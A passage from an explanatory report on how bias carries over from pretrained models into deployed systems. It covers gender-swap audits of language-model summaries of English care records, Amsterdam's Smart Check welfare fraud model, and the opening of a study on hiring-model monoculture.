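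The second task was to detect toxic comments among about 130,000 from Wikipedia discussion pages. The source model mattered somewhat more in this task than in the first. A typical increase in the model's negative associations with a group was associated with 3.7% more false alarms about that group, while a 10% rise in toxic mentions of the group in the task data was associated with 6.3% more false alarms.

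These results suggest that deployers should fix their task data, but simple fixes failed. Balancing the numbers of women and men in each occupation left the pattern of bias almost unchanged. When the researchers deleted every comment that mentioned a group, the pre-trained model still had much the same biases. It classed the single word "gay" as toxic, which it had presumably learned from insults on the web. In a model without pre-training, the same deletion removed the earlier pattern of bias. So a model can get biases about a group from pre-training even when the task data don't mention that group, and a deployer can't remove those biases just by deleting the mentions.

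### Overwriting bias in image models

More careful changes to the task data can counteract bias from pretraining, at least for images. In *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, Wang and Russakovsky (2023) trained an image-recognition network to tell men from women in photographs of celebrities, to make it highly sensitive to gender. They then fine-tuned it to detect 11 other attributes, using 1,024 photographs for each, and compared it with networks first trained to detect something less gendered, such as hats.

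Starting from the gendered network produced more bias for earrings, brown hair, blond hair and bags under the eyes, but made no difference for seven other attributes. The source model mattered most when an attribute was hard to see, when it was strongly linked to gender in the task data, and when there were few photographs. For bags under the eyes, the difference between the gendered network and the others disappeared at around 4,096 photographs.

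The researchers then changed the mix of photographs. In one test, women made up 20% of the people with bags under their eyes in the fine-tuning data, and the rate at which a widely used pre-trained model wrongly detected bags was 46 percentage points higher for men than for women. Raising women's share to 30% cut the gap to 27 points with no loss of accuracy. At 40%, the gap was 5 points and accuracy fell slightly.

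The same approach helped a model recognise objects from poorer countries. A model pre-trained mostly on pictures from richer countries recognised 8.4% of household objects in a worldwide collection, while one pre-trained on more varied pictures recognised 13.1%. Both had been fine-tuned on 128 pictures, a tenth of them from the worldwide collection. Increasing that share to a fifth, by using about 13 more pictures from the collection, raised the first model's score to 21.7%.

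It is unclear why rebalancing worked here but not on the biographies. Steed and colleagues point out that changing the number of women's biographies doesn't change how people write them. A classifier can still detect differences in wording between biographies of female and male surgeons. Changing the mix of photographs broke the link between gender and the attribute more directly.

Wang and Russakovsky also retrained every layer of their networks. They suspect that an earlier experiment by other researchers found more persistent bias because it froze some layers. If they are right, a deployer that saves money by training only a small part of a model should expect more of the source model's bias to remain.

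### Prompting a finished model

Many deployers now prompt a finished model instead of fine-tuning it. This leaves the weights unchanged, and there may be no task data to override the model's biases. In *Evaluating Gender Bias Transfer between Pre-trained and Prompt-Adapted Language Models*, Mackraz, Sivakumar and colleagues (2024) tested four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters: Falcon, Mistral and two versions of Llama 3.

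They used WinoBias, a set of 3,160 sentences that each contain two occupations and a pronoun. In "The doctor phoned the nurse because she was late", for example, "she" could be either person. To measure intrinsic bias, the researchers first let the model continue a text about the sentence. They then asked it a multiple-choice question about who the pronoun referred to, with "unknown" as an option. For each occupation, the bias is the rate at which the model picks it when the pronoun is male, minus the rate when the pronoun is female.

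Across 40 occupations, the two sets of results had a correlation of at least 0.94 in all four models. The correlation stayed at 0.92 or above when the prompt told the model to be fair or to be biased.

Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) extended the test to other groups in a follow-up, *Bias after Prompting*. They asked the smaller Llama 3 model questions from BBQ, this time ones where the text gives the answer.

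| Group attribute | Correlation, instructions only | Correlation, with three worked examples |
|---|---|---|
| Gender (WinoBias, four models) | 0.94 to 0.98 | 0.94 to 0.98 |
| Socio-economic status | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Age | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Physical appearance | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Religion | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| Sexual orientation | 0.47 | 0.69 |
| Nationality | 0.42 | 0.66 |

The figure for age is much weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers calculated it from only two classes, old and not old, with five runs of each. Two tight clusters of points always lie close to a straight line, so a correlation near 1 (or −1) is almost guaranteed. The figure for socio-economic status may have the same problem. Gender is a much better test because it has 40 occupations.

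Even for gender, the intrinsic test and the task use the same sentences, so the experiment nearly measures the same thing twice. Sivakumar and colleagues regard this as a strength because, they argue, earlier researchers may have missed bias transfer by measuring the model and the task in incompatible ways. That criticism is fair, but a deployer usually wants to know whether a general bias score predicts behaviour on a quite different task, such as summarising a case file, and these experiments don't show that it does.

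The type of model might also explain the contrast with the earlier results. RoBERTa is much smaller than these models and fills in missing words, while they generate text. However, Sivakumar and colleagues mention an earlier study that fine-tuned both types and found little transfer in either. This suggests that the method of adaptation matters more than the type of model, although noisy measurements might also explain that study's result.

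### What a correlation of 0.9 shows

The figures above are Pearson correlations, which show how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line. A rank correlation compares only their order. Neither measures the amount of bias, so a correlation of 0.9 doesn't mean that nine-tenths of the bias remains. The table gives an invented example, in percentage points, where a plus sign means that the model leans towards men.

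| Occupation | Bias before prompting | Bias after prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanic | +40 | +20 |
| Guard | +20 | +8 |
| Cook | +10 | +9 |
| Cashier | −20 | −10 |
| Nurse | −40 | −18 |

Ignoring the signs, the average bias falls from 26 points to 13, exactly half. The order hardly changes, since only the guard and the cook swap places. With *n* occupations and a difference in rank *d* for each, the rank correlation is

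1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)) = 1 − (6 × 2) / (5 × 24) = 0.9

The Pearson correlation is even higher, at 0.99. If prompting had halved every figure exactly, both correlations would be 1.

The results were similar for the larger Llama 3 model. Its average bias was 22.0% in free continuation and 9.9% on the multiple-choice questions, and the two were strongly correlated (0.94). Prompting removed more than half of the bias, and the remaining bias affected largely the same occupations.

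A deployer can therefore use a high correlation to decide which groups or occupations to check first, but not to estimate how many people the system will treat unfairly, because that depends on the size of the gap. A correlation also doesn't prove that one bias causes another, as in the case of the biographies. This is less of a worry with prompting, because the same weights produce both results and there is no large task dataset that could cause both.

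### Debiasing prompts

Deployers that can't change a model's weights can still change its prompt, but this had little effect on bias when Mackraz and colleagues tested the smaller Llama 3 model. With a neutral instruction and three worked examples, the model's average bias was 25.7%. It fell to 23.2% when the prompt asked the model to promote gender equality and used examples that went against stereotypes. It rose only to 31.1% when the prompt asked the model to embrace misogyny and used stereotyped examples.

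Sivakumar and colleagues compared more elaborate methods. In one, the model explains possible stereotypes before answering. In another, it first gets the question with neutral placeholders in place of the loaded words, then the original. They also tried opening the prompt with a reversed stereotype, such as "all flutists are men". The table gives the average bias, with its correlation with the model's intrinsic bias in brackets.

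| Prompt | Llama 3 70B | Falcon 40B |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral instruction | 9.9% (0.94) | 28.2% (0.97) |
| Request for fairness | 11.8% (0.94) | 29.7% (0.98) |
| Explanation of stereotypes first | 9.0% (0.92) | 30.9% (0.97) |
| Neutral placeholders first | 6.0% (0.88) | 18.0% (0.93) |
| Reversed stereotype, "all" | 29.0% (−0.80) | 15.5% (0.87) |
| Reversed stereotype, "most" | 18.1% (−0.74) | 12.3% (0.58) |

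The reversed stereotypes reduced bias in Falcon but roughly doubled or tripled it in Llama. The negative correlations show that Llama now associated women with jobs it had previously linked to men. Anyone looking only for a high correlation would have concluded that the prompt had worked, even though Llama was treating the sexes more unequally than before.

Placeholders worked best overall. They cut bias in the smaller Llama 3 model to 5.7%, compared with about 29% when the prompt began with an irrelevant sentence such as "all people are alive". But they reduced Falcon's accuracy from 93% to 77%. On the questions about other groups, giving the smaller Llama model a fair-minded role and asking it to reconsider its answer lowered its accuracy on sexual orientation from 92% to 54%. No method worked consistently across models and groups.

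All four models date from 2023 or 2024, and current ones are far more capable. Sivakumar and colleagues suspect that better reasoning makes debiasing prompts more effective, but their evidence is mixed. The placeholder method weakened the correlation more in the small Llama model than in the large one, which reasons better. Asking the small model to think step by step left its bias at 34.4%, higher than with three worked examples. A debiasing prompt may work better on a newer model, but a deployer has to measure the gap and the accuracy on its own task to find out.

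### Models that link images and text

CLIP models turn pictures and text into lists of numbers, so that a picture's list is close to those of captions that fit it. Developers use these models both as they are and as components for further training, which makes them useful for testing whether the method of adaptation affects whether biases carry over.

Ghate, Charlesworth and colleagues (2025) tested two CLIP models and the related BLIP-2, without further training, in *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models*. In one experiment they took 1,000 face images from each of six groups, such as Black women and White men. For each face, they measured whether the model placed it closer to pleasant or unpleasant words. They then had the model retrieve the 500 sentences that best matched the face, and averaged people's pleasantness ratings of the words in those sentences. Across 114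 analyses of this general kind, the average rank correlation between a model's associations and what it retrieved was 0.83.

This is strong carry-over, but a high correlation is to be expected because both measures rely on the same distances between pictures and words. Ghate and colleagues reply that the link isn't automatic, because it varies between groups. When BLIP-2 retrieved pictures to match a description, the correlation was 0.51 for Asian men and 0.86 for White women.

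How much bias a model can carry over depends partly on the data its provider trained it on. Ghate, Slaughter and Wilson (2025), in *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*, found that CLIP models trained on data selected with sophisticated quality filters tended to be more biased. Models that performed better on tasks were often more biased too, so a deployer that picks the top performer may be picking a more biased model.

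The results differ when developers train the models further. In *From Global to Local*, Ramos, Hirota and colleagues (2025) connected 29 CLIP models to language models whose weights they kept fixed. They trained the combined systems to answer questions about pictures or write captions. Across 28 comparisons of a bias measure taken before this training with one taken after it, they found no consistent relationship.

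Part of the problem is measurement, because a single bias score for a source model may be a poor guide to its bias on a particular deployer's pictures. Ramos and colleagues sorted their test pictures into clusters and ranked the models by gender bias on each. The correlation with the overall ranking was 0.59 for pictures with watermarks but −0.01 for sports pictures. The model with the fourth-lowest gender bias overall was the most biased on pictures of guitars.

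The researchers also found that the 29 models' internal representations became more alike during the further training, whichever CLIP model they had started from. This would explain why differences in bias at the start didn't predict differences at the end. The finished systems could still have been biased. If they shared a language model, for example, any bias in it would affect all of them and wouldn't show up in a comparison between them.

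### Two source models and 19 datasets

A deployer that does fine-tune has to choose both a source model and a dataset. In *How do datasets, developers, and models affect biases in a low-resourced language?*, Das, Guha and Semaan (2025) varied both for Bengali sentiment analysis, which labels a text as positive, negative or neutral. They fine-tuned mBERT, which covers many languages, and BanglaBERT, which was built for Bengali, on each of 19 datasets. They then compared the 38 resulting systems on similar texts that signalled different identities.

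| Identity | Systems giving it significantly higher scores |
|---|---|
| Male / female | 61% / 24% |
| Muslim / Hindu | 61% / 24% |
| Bangladeshi / Indian | 50% / 26% |

These figures show how much the task data can matter. About 23 of the 38 systems favoured men and nine favoured women. Each of the two source models accounts for 19 systems, so both produced some that favoured men, and at least one also produced some that favoured women. The source model alone therefore can't have determined the direction of the bias.

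The source model still made a difference, since systems built on BanglaBERT were generally less biased than those built on mBERT. But no dataset was free of bias, and those with little bias on one kind of identity often had a lot on another. Das and colleagues found no statistically significant link between these biases and the backgrounds of the datasets' developers, most of whom were male, Muslim and Bangladeshi, so a deployer can't judge a dataset's bias by who made it.

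### When the source model matters most

The source model matters most when a deployer only writes a prompt or fine-tunes on a few hundred examples. It also matters more when the input doesn't determine the answer. The larger Llama 3 model had an average bias of 17.1% on sentences where the pronoun could refer to either person, but 2.7% where the sentence made clear which person it meant. Wang and Russakovsky found a similar pattern with attributes that were hard to see. In a real service, the equivalent is a borderline case with little evidence.

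The task data matter most when a deployer retrains the whole model on thousands of examples, especially if those examples link a group to an outcome. An employer that fine-tunes a model on its past hiring decisions should worry more about bias in those decisions than about the provider's bias score.

This division is less certain for today's largest models. The experiments that showed fine-tuning overriding bias used small models, and none compared prompting with full fine-tuning on the same large language model and task. Yang and colleagues wrote in 2026 that the sources and effects of bias across data, models and applications remain poorly understood.

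A deployer can get a more direct answer by running its own counterfactual test with two source models and, if it fine-tunes, with two versions of the task data. If changing the model alters the gap between groups more than changing the data does, a better source model will probably help more than further work on the dataset.

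## Care records in English councils and welfare checks in Amsterdam

English councils buy tools built on language models to write up and summarise notes about people who need care. Amsterdam trained a much simpler model to pick out welfare applications for investigation. In both cases, outsiders have used real records to measure how a model treats different groups. The bias in the English case comes from the underlying language model, while in Amsterdam it came from the city's own data and choices.

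### Swapping the gender in 617 care records

Long-term care includes help with everyday tasks such as washing and dressing, and English councils allocate it by need. *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025) tested whether language models summarise the same needs differently for a woman and a man. It used a London council's records from 2010 to 2020. Each was a "pen portrait", a social worker's description of a person's needs at the time of an assessment.

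This is a counterfactual test, and its formal standard is known as counterfactual fairness. A model meets it if changing the person's gender, and nothing else, leaves the probability of every output the same:

P(Ŷ<sub>A←a</sub> = y | A = a, X = x) = P(Ŷ<sub>A←a′</sub> = y | A = a, X = x), for every y

Here A is the person's gender, X is everything else in the record and Ŷ is the model's output. The arrow means the tester sets the gender to that value. This is easy to check when the output is a number, such as an insurance premium, but two summaries are rarely identical word for word, so Rickman looked for consistent differences across many pairs of summaries.

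Rickman began with 2,030 pen portraits of at least 200 words. He removed near-duplicates, texts of more than 500 words, and texts that would not describe a comparable situation with the gender changed, such as those that mentioned a mastectomy or domestic violence. Llama 3, a language model from Meta, corrected the spelling and punctuation of each remaining text and then wrote a gender-swapped version. Rickman kept a pair only if both versions had the same number of sentences and the same number of words in each sentence, not counting words like "man" and "woman". This left 617 pairs, 361 originally about women and 256 about men.

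Four models summarised both versions: Llama 3, Google's Gemma, and two models from 2019, Meta's BART and Google's T5. Each model summarised each version at six maximum lengths, from 50 tokens to no limit, which makes 617 × 2 × 4 × 6 = 29,616 summaries, or 14,808 pairs. LSE's press release, *AI tools risk downplaying women’s health needs in social care* (2025), mistakenly gives 29,616 as the number of pairs.

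### Sentiment, themes and single words

Rickman compared the summaries in three ways. The first was sentiment analysis, in which a program scores how positive each sentence is. Rickman tried three programs and dropped one because it was itself biased, giving different scores to the men's and women's versions of the original notes. A regression on the scores from the other two accounted for some records being more negative than others, whichever model summarised them.

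For the second comparison, Rickman drew up lists of terms on four themes: physical health, mental health, physical appearance, and subjective language such as "rude". The original notes used these terms equally often for both genders, so any difference in the summaries came from the models. A chi-squared test shows whether a difference is larger than chance would explain. With *M* uses for men and *F* for women, the statistic is

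(*M* − *F*)² / (*M* + *F*)

Gemma used 15,065 physical health terms for men and 14,391 for women, which gives a chi-squared statistic of 674² / 29,456, or 15.4. If gender made no difference, a value at least that high would occur in fewer than one in 10,000 tests.

Testing four models on four themes makes 16 tests. If the tests are independent, there is a 56% chance that at least one looks significant at the usual 5% level by luck alone. Rickman therefore used the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which, in outline, ranks the p-values from smallest to largest, then multiplies each by the number of tests and divides it by its rank. T5 used more subjective language for men, with a p-value of 0.035, which would be significant in a single test. That p-value was the fifth smallest of the 16, so the corrected value is 0.035 × 16/5, or 0.11, which is not significant.

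The third comparison covered every word in the summaries. Because this involved thousands of tests, a word had to pass both the corrected chi-squared test (or an equivalent for rare words) and a regression that accounted for which record the word came from.

### What Gemma left out

Llama 3 showed no significant difference between women and men on any of the three comparisons. Gemma showed differences on all of them.

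| Terms used | Gemma, women | Gemma, men | Llama 3, women | Llama 3, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical health | 14,391 | 15,065 | 13,696 | 13,618 |
| Mental health | 3,351 | 3,623 | 2,930 | 2,912 |
| Physical appearance | 1,832 | 2,014 | 1,854 | 1,844 |
| Subjective language | 22,143 | 22,153 | 14,958 | 14,767 |

Each column covers 3,702 summaries, so the average gap is small, at roughly one extra health term in every four of Gemma's summaries of men. In some pairs, though, the difference was large. A reader of one pair would probably visit Mr Smith before Mrs Smith, although both were 84 and lived alone. Gemma described Mr Smith as "an 84-year-old man who lives alone and has a complex medical history", and added that he had no care package and poor mobility. It described Mrs Smith as independent "despite her limitations" and able to look after herself.

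Gemma's summaries of women were slightly more positive in sentiment than its summaries of men. This doesn't benefit the women, because a sentence saying that someone cannot wash alone is negative but gets them help. However, sentiment is weak evidence by itself, because the two programs that scored it hardly agreed (their correlation was 0.09) and showed opposite gender differences for BART.

Gemma used "unable" 373 times for men and 276 for women, "complex" 167 times for men and 105 for women, and "disabled" 18 times for men and once for women. But it also used "able" and "happy" more often for men, so it did not simply portray men as worse off. Its statements about men, both good and bad, were more definite than its statements about women. The word "text" appeared 5,042 times in women's summaries and 2,726 times in men's, because Gemma often began a woman's summary by saying that the text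 described her needs, without saying what they were.

Hardly any of the differences came from invented facts. Rickman searched all the summaries for 54 medical terms and found only 18 cases where a model used one that was not in the original notes. The main problem was omission, which someone checking for false statements would miss.

### How well the test holds up

Using Llama 3 to prepare the texts can't explain Gemma's results, since Gemma was given both versions of the same prose. But it may have made Llama 3 look less biased than it is, because Llama 3 was summarising text it had itself rewritten. Real notes contain typing errors and unfinished sentences, and Llama 3 might show more bias when summarising those. Repeating the study with another program making the swaps would show whether this affected Llama 3's results.

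Random variation is another concern, because the models ran on their default settings and produce a different summary each time. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), a gender-swap audit of emergency triage, measured the variation between identical runs to compare it with the effect of gender. Rickman did not measure this variation, but repeated the analysis on about 400 invented case notes and found the same pattern in both models. Llama 3's summaries also vary at random, but showed no consistent gender gap.

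The theme results are a little less certain than their p-values suggest. The chi-squared test treats every word as separate evidence, although each model wrote six summaries of each version of a person's record. The single-word results share part of this problem, because their regression allowed for differences between records but still treated the six summaries of each version as independent.

Gemma had 34 words with a significant gender difference, against 21 for BART and two for T5. These figures don't establish that Gemma is more biased than the 2019 models, because its summaries contained more than twice as many health terms as BART's, and longer texts make differences easier to detect. Comparing Gemma with Llama 3 is fairer because they used similar numbers of health terms.

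Gemma and Llama 3 both came out in 2024, and the tested versions had seven and eight billion parameters, so a council could not have told from age or size which model would describe women less directly. A general bias score might not have helped either. In experiments by Mackraz and colleagues, the smaller Llama 3 model relied heavily on gender when matching pronouns to occupations, yet Llama 3 showed no gender gap on care notes. Rickman also cites other research that found more gender bias in Llama 3 when it summarised Wikipedia content.

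The reason the two models differ is unknown. *Sex and gender in digital mental health*, a 2026 paper, attributes the gap to "one model's training choices". That must be right in a broad sense, since both models summarised the same records, but those choices include the web pages, the filters, the example summaries and the preference training, and Rickman's experiment cannot show which of them caused the gap. The paper also reports that Gemma recast women's physical problems as emotional ones, whereas Rickman found that Gemma used more mental health terms for men.

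Comparing Gemma's base model with its finished version might show whether post-training created the gap, but base models don't reliably summarize when asked. Tracing the gap to particular texts would require the training data, which Google has not released.

### The models councils use

More than half of England's councils use language models to support social workers, according to LSE, but it is unclear which models. Newcastle City Council's *Magic Notes*, an official transparency record from December 2025, describes a tool from the company Beam that records and transcribes conversations with residents, then drafts a summary using an OpenAI model. Nottinghamshire County Council uses the same tool, also with an OpenAI model. Neither council's public record mentions Gemma or Llama.

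Rickman's figures therefore don't measure bias in these councils' tools. They show that a capable model can understate women's needs in this kind of work, and that another model given the same notes may not. OpenAI's models could resemble either. They are probably much larger than the two Rickman ran on a consumer graphics card, but their size doesn't guarantee that they avoid this bias.

Rickman's models also had a different task. They condensed notes that a social worker had already written, while Magic Notes summarises a conversation that the social worker has just had. Magic Notes summaries are easier to check because the social worker can remember what was left out, though someone who opens the file a year later can't.

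Similar tools are spreading to other services. *Transcribing trust* (Parker, 2025) mentions British government projects for the justice system and for hospital discharge summaries. A gender-swap test would work in many such settings, but not all. In an asylum claim, for example, changing the applicant's gender may change the danger they face, so the two versions might not be comparable. Rickman removed records that mentioned domestic violence for much the same reason.

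### From a softer summary to less care

Rickman did not observe any care decisions. A biased summary would reduce a woman's care only if several things happened in turn, and the evidence is stronger for some of them than for others.

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| A model's summary feeds into decisions about care | Newcastle's record says that its summaries inform assessments and care planning |
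| The summary understates a woman's needs | Rickman showed this for Gemma, but did not test the OpenAI models |
| The social worker doesn't correct it | Some social workers report checking summaries for only two minutes, but this doesn't show how many omissions they miss |
| The reader judges her needs to be lower | Rickman cites research in intensive care where the way software presented records affected staff's errors, but did not test readers of these summaries |
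| She gets less care, or gets it later | Rickman infers this from the rule that councils allocate care by need |

An assessor who meets the woman in person may also form a different impression from the one in the file. Rickman expects this to reduce the effect but not remove it. An experiment could test the last two steps by randomly giving social workers the male or female summary of the same case and asking how many hours of care the person needs. If the answers hardly differed, Gemma's vague language would be mainly a representational harm. But even a difference of half an hour a week would matter across thousands of women.

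### How social workers check the summaries

In February 2026, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, published *Scribe and Prejudice*, a study of how social workers use these tools. Its researchers carried out 39 interviews, mostly with social workers, covering 17 local authorities in England and Scotland. They asked about people's experiences and did not test the tools for bias, so the study can't show how often bias occurs.

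Most interviewees liked the tools. Oliver Bruff, one of the researchers, presented the findings on the day of publication in the CELCIS webinar *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?*. Some social workers had halved the time they spent writing documents, while others saved only a few minutes. Interviewees also described serious errors. One summary mentioned suicidal thoughts that nobody had raised in the conversation. Another gave details about the weather or a pet when the point was that a child's parents were having distressing arguments.

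All the authorities relied on social workers to catch such errors, but there was little agreement on what checking involved. Some spent two minutes looking for glaring mistakes, while others went through the summary line by line, which took so long that the tool saved them no time. Interviewees were confident that they caught the errors in their own records, yet several had seen possible AI errors in their colleagues' work, which suggests that some of this confidence was misplaced.

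Gender bias is harder to catch than an invented symptom. Parker (2026), one of the institute's directors, makes this point about low-level but persistent bias in summaries in *Scribe and prejudice?*, an article on the study. Each sentence about Mrs Smith may be true, and her social worker never sees what the model would have written about Mr Smith. By checking more carefully, the social worker could restore a missing diagnosis but would not see a pattern across hundreds of people.

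Councils' own evaluations could reveal bias, but most don't look for it. According to a summary of the study by CASCAIDr (2026), an advice organisation for adult social care, councils mainly measured hours saved, assessments completed and waiting lists, and there was almost no systematic evidence on whether the tools affected the fairness of decisions. That focus is understandable, since councils buy the tools to cope with staff shortages and have to show that the money was well spent. A few better-funded authorities did more thorough evaluations and involved people with experience of care. But Parker writes that buyers have no detailed information on how the tools compare on bias, even though one was used by 85 authorities in 2025.

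Newcastle council's record lists unfair outcomes from faulty transcripts or summaries as a risk, particularly for people with strong accents. As safeguards, it cites the supplier's figure of 98% transcription accuracy, tested templates and checks by staff. The accuracy figure measures how correctly the tool transcribes speech, but not which facts the summary keeps. The record lists no comparison of summaries for women and men.

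Stephen Morgan, who runs social work services in Dumfries and Galloway, told the CELCIS webinar that he thinks of the tool as a Dictaphone and a typist. His council requires staff to edit every note and has managers check the quality of records. The comparison fits the transcript well but the summary badly, because a typist does not choose which of a person's problems to leave out.

Public support for the tools seems to depend on human checks. At the same webinar, Jed Meers of the University of York described an experiment in which English carers read about a care assessment. They rated the process far worse when the description of the AI summary did not mention that a social worker had checked it. If people accept these tools because someone checks the output, a two-minute skim is a weak basis for their trust.

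### Amsterdam's fraud model

Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an investigation by MIT Technology Review and two partners, describes an earlier Dutch disaster with automated fraud detection. It emerged in 2019 that the national government had used an algorithm to build risk profiles of parents who claimed childcare benefits. The authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud over six years, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. Many families fell into debt, and the government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

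Amsterdam's caseworkers screen each new welfare application and send suspicious ones to investigators, who can ask for bank statements and visit people's homes. Investigators find nothing wrong in more than half of these cases. The city began designing Smart Check in 2019 to take over the screening, hoping to investigate fewer people while finding more faulty applications.

The city trained Smart Check from scratch on about 3,400 past investigations. It was an explainable boosting machine, not a foundation model. This type of model learns how each characteristic of an application affects the risk and adds the effects together, so staff can see what raised a person's score. Smart Check used 15 characteristics, such as assets and earlier benefit claims, and flagged anyone who scored above 0.56. The city left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can stand in for ethnicity.

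The model was still biased despite these precautions. The city ran it on applications from 2021 and 2022 and had experts reinvestigate the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* reports the results of Lighthouse's own analysis, for which the city ran tests on the data and returned totals. The table converts the percentages for the original model into numbers of people.

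| Out of 1,000 applicants in each group | Not Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 530 | 346 |
| Wrongly flagged | 177 | 137 |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 33% | 40% |
| Share flagged among people who did not merit investigation | 44% | 26% |

The model disadvantaged people without Dutch nationality on three of the four measures, and Dutch people on the fourth, the share of flags that were wrong. Applicants with a non-Western nationality fared worst, as the model wrongly flagged them at almost twice the rate for applicants with a Western nationality.

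The city chose to equalise the share of each whole group that the model wrongly flags (the second row), because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. That aim is reasonable, but meeting it does not give innocent people in each group the same chance of being flagged. The figures imply that 403 of the 1,000 non-Dutch applicants and 530 of the 1,000 Dutch ones did not merit investigation. If the model wrongly flagged 137 people in each group, the chance would be 34% for an innocent non-Dutch applicant and 26% for an innocent Dutch one.

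These figures also depend on investigators' judgements about who deserved investigation, and the city admitted those judgements were partly subjective. If investigators had been too quick to suspect migrants, some of the flags counted as correct were wrong too.

The city had also run the same kind of check on its caseworkers and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. The model was more likely to wrongly flag men and people without Dutch nationality, so it did not simply copy the caseworkers' bias, even though the city had trained it on their investigations.

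### Reweighting and the pilot

To correct the model, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. Suppose the data contain 100 Western and 100 non-Western applicants, and investigators judged 40 of the Western and 60 of the non-Western applicants worth investigating. If each of those 40 counts as 1.25 people and each of those 60 as 0.83, both groups contribute 50 applicants worth investigating. The remaining Western applicants count as 0.83 each and the remaining non-Western ones as 1.25, which keeps each group's total at 100. This should make the model less likely to give applicants high scores for characteristics that non-Western applicants tend to share.

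On the test data, this made Western and non-Western applicants about equally likely to be wrongly flagged, and the city's own tests showed a 20% improvement in accuracy over caseworkers. But Lighthouse Reports found that the gap in the share of wrong flags had grown, and so had the gap between full-time parents and other applicants. The city had not checked whether the model treated parents differently.

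In 2023 Amsterdam ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the reweighted model. The model was again biased, but in the opposite direction. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely than others. The model also flagged more people than caseworkers had and was hardly better at finding applications that merited investigation.

The model probably produced the extra flags because over half of the cases in its training data merited investigation, while caseworkers normally flag only about 7% of people. Lighthouse Reports suggests that a higher threshold would have fixed this. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain, and some of it may be chance. If the model wrongly flagged 80 of 800 men and 98 of 800 women, to use invented numbers, the women's rate would be 22% higher. A gap at least that large would arise about 15% of the time even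 if the model treated both groups identically.

According to the Pulitzer Center, a human reviewed each application alongside the model during the pilot, but Lighthouse Reports says that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could no longer compare the two. If Lighthouse Reports is correct, the city knew that the model was biased but not whether caseworkers would have treated the same applicants better.

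The project manager wanted another year to improve the model, but Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, ended the project in November 2023. He later said that an algorithm with so much bias would have been very hard to justify. The city had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on consultants. In March 2022, a council of benefit recipients and advocates had called for the project to stop, arguing that screening everyone was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Reweighting could not have addressed that objection.

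### Control over a model

Amsterdam had far more control over Smart Check than an English council has over a bought tool.

| | Amsterdam's Smart Check | A bought tool for care notes |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The city chose the past cases and reweighted them | The provider chooses the data, and the council usually can't see them |
| What the model considers | The city removed age after objections from benefit recipients | The council can't remove what the model has learned about gender |
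| Settings | The city could change the threshold | The council may influence the instructions |
| Updates | The city decided when to retrain | The supplier or provider changes the model |
| Testing for bias | The city needed fresh investigations to find out who had been wrongly flagged | The council can compare summaries of gender-swapped notes |

Councils have some control over the tool's output through its prompts. Camden Council says in *Adult Social Care use of BEAM/Magic Notes* that it agreed the built-in prompts with the supplier. It could ask for a prompt that tells the tool to list every diagnosis and every task the person can't do alone, which would leave less room for a vague opening about what the text describes. Debiasing prompts worked unpredictably in earlier experiments, so the council would have to test the new prompt on its own notes.

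A council can test for bias more easily than Amsterdam could. Amsterdam needed investigators to establish who had been wrongly flagged, and their judgements could be biased too. A gender-swap test doesn't require such judgements, and Rickman has published the code for one. A council could run it on a few hundred old records before signing a contract and again whenever the supplier changes the model. Newcastle's record lists only "an OpenAI large language model" without a version, so an outsider could not repeat a test on the same model.

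Small councils may not have the staff for this. The government has built its own transcription tool, Minute, which 22 councils tried, according to the Local Government Association's *Community led innovation in local government*. With a shared tool, one public body could run the test for all the councils using it. If a council finds a gap, it can ask for a different model, use the tool only for transcripts, or stop using it. It can't retrain the model as Amsterdam did, although retraining did not solve the problem there.

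Councils could also test their social workers, as Amsterdam tested its caseworkers. Rickman compared models with each other, not with social workers, who may also describe women's needs less directly. Parker thinks the tools' notes may be as good as an overstretched social worker's, or better. A council could find out by asking social workers to summarise the same gender-swapped records. When Amsterdam dropped Smart Check, it went back to caseworkers whose screening it already knew was biased against women and Dutch nationals. Its promised report on human bias has been postponed several times.

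## CV screening and the effect of many employers using similar models

A council that finds its summarising tool biased can switch to another model. A job applicant rejected by a biased CV screening tool can apply to another employer, but this only helps if that employer's tool decides differently.

Human recruiters decide differently from one another. Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) sent more than 83,000 fictitious applications to large US companies and found that a distinctively Black name lowered the chance of a reply by 2.1 percentage points on average. The companies differed widely in how much they discriminated, so a Black applicant who did badly at one could do better at another. If all those companies used language models with the same bias, this variety would disappear. Researchers call the widespread use of the same or similar algorithms "algorithmic monoculture", by analogy with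 farms that all grow one crop and can lose it to one disease.

In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) tested whether models from ten providers share hiring biases, and whether those biases come from pre-training or post-training.

### One applicant in eight versions

Each test gave a model a vacancy and two applicants, and asked which to interview. The researchers generated the vacancies and applicants from large datasets of US job adverts and online career profiles, covering 76 mostly graduate occupations, from civil engineers to graphic designers. Each applicant's profile consisted of a name, a job title, a degree, a university, a graduation year and a few skills.

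One of the two applicants was the test applicant, who appeared in eight versions. Each version combined a name typical of a Black or White man or woman with a graduation year that implied an age of 22 to 35 or 45 to 58. The other applicant stayed the same throughout. The model judged each version 20 times, with the test applicant listed first in half of the runs, because models can favour a position in the list. With ten tests per occupation, each model made 121,600 decisions. The researchers ran both the base and the post-trained version of each model, including Olmo 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5. All ten came out in 2025 or later and have between 14 and 35 billion parameters.

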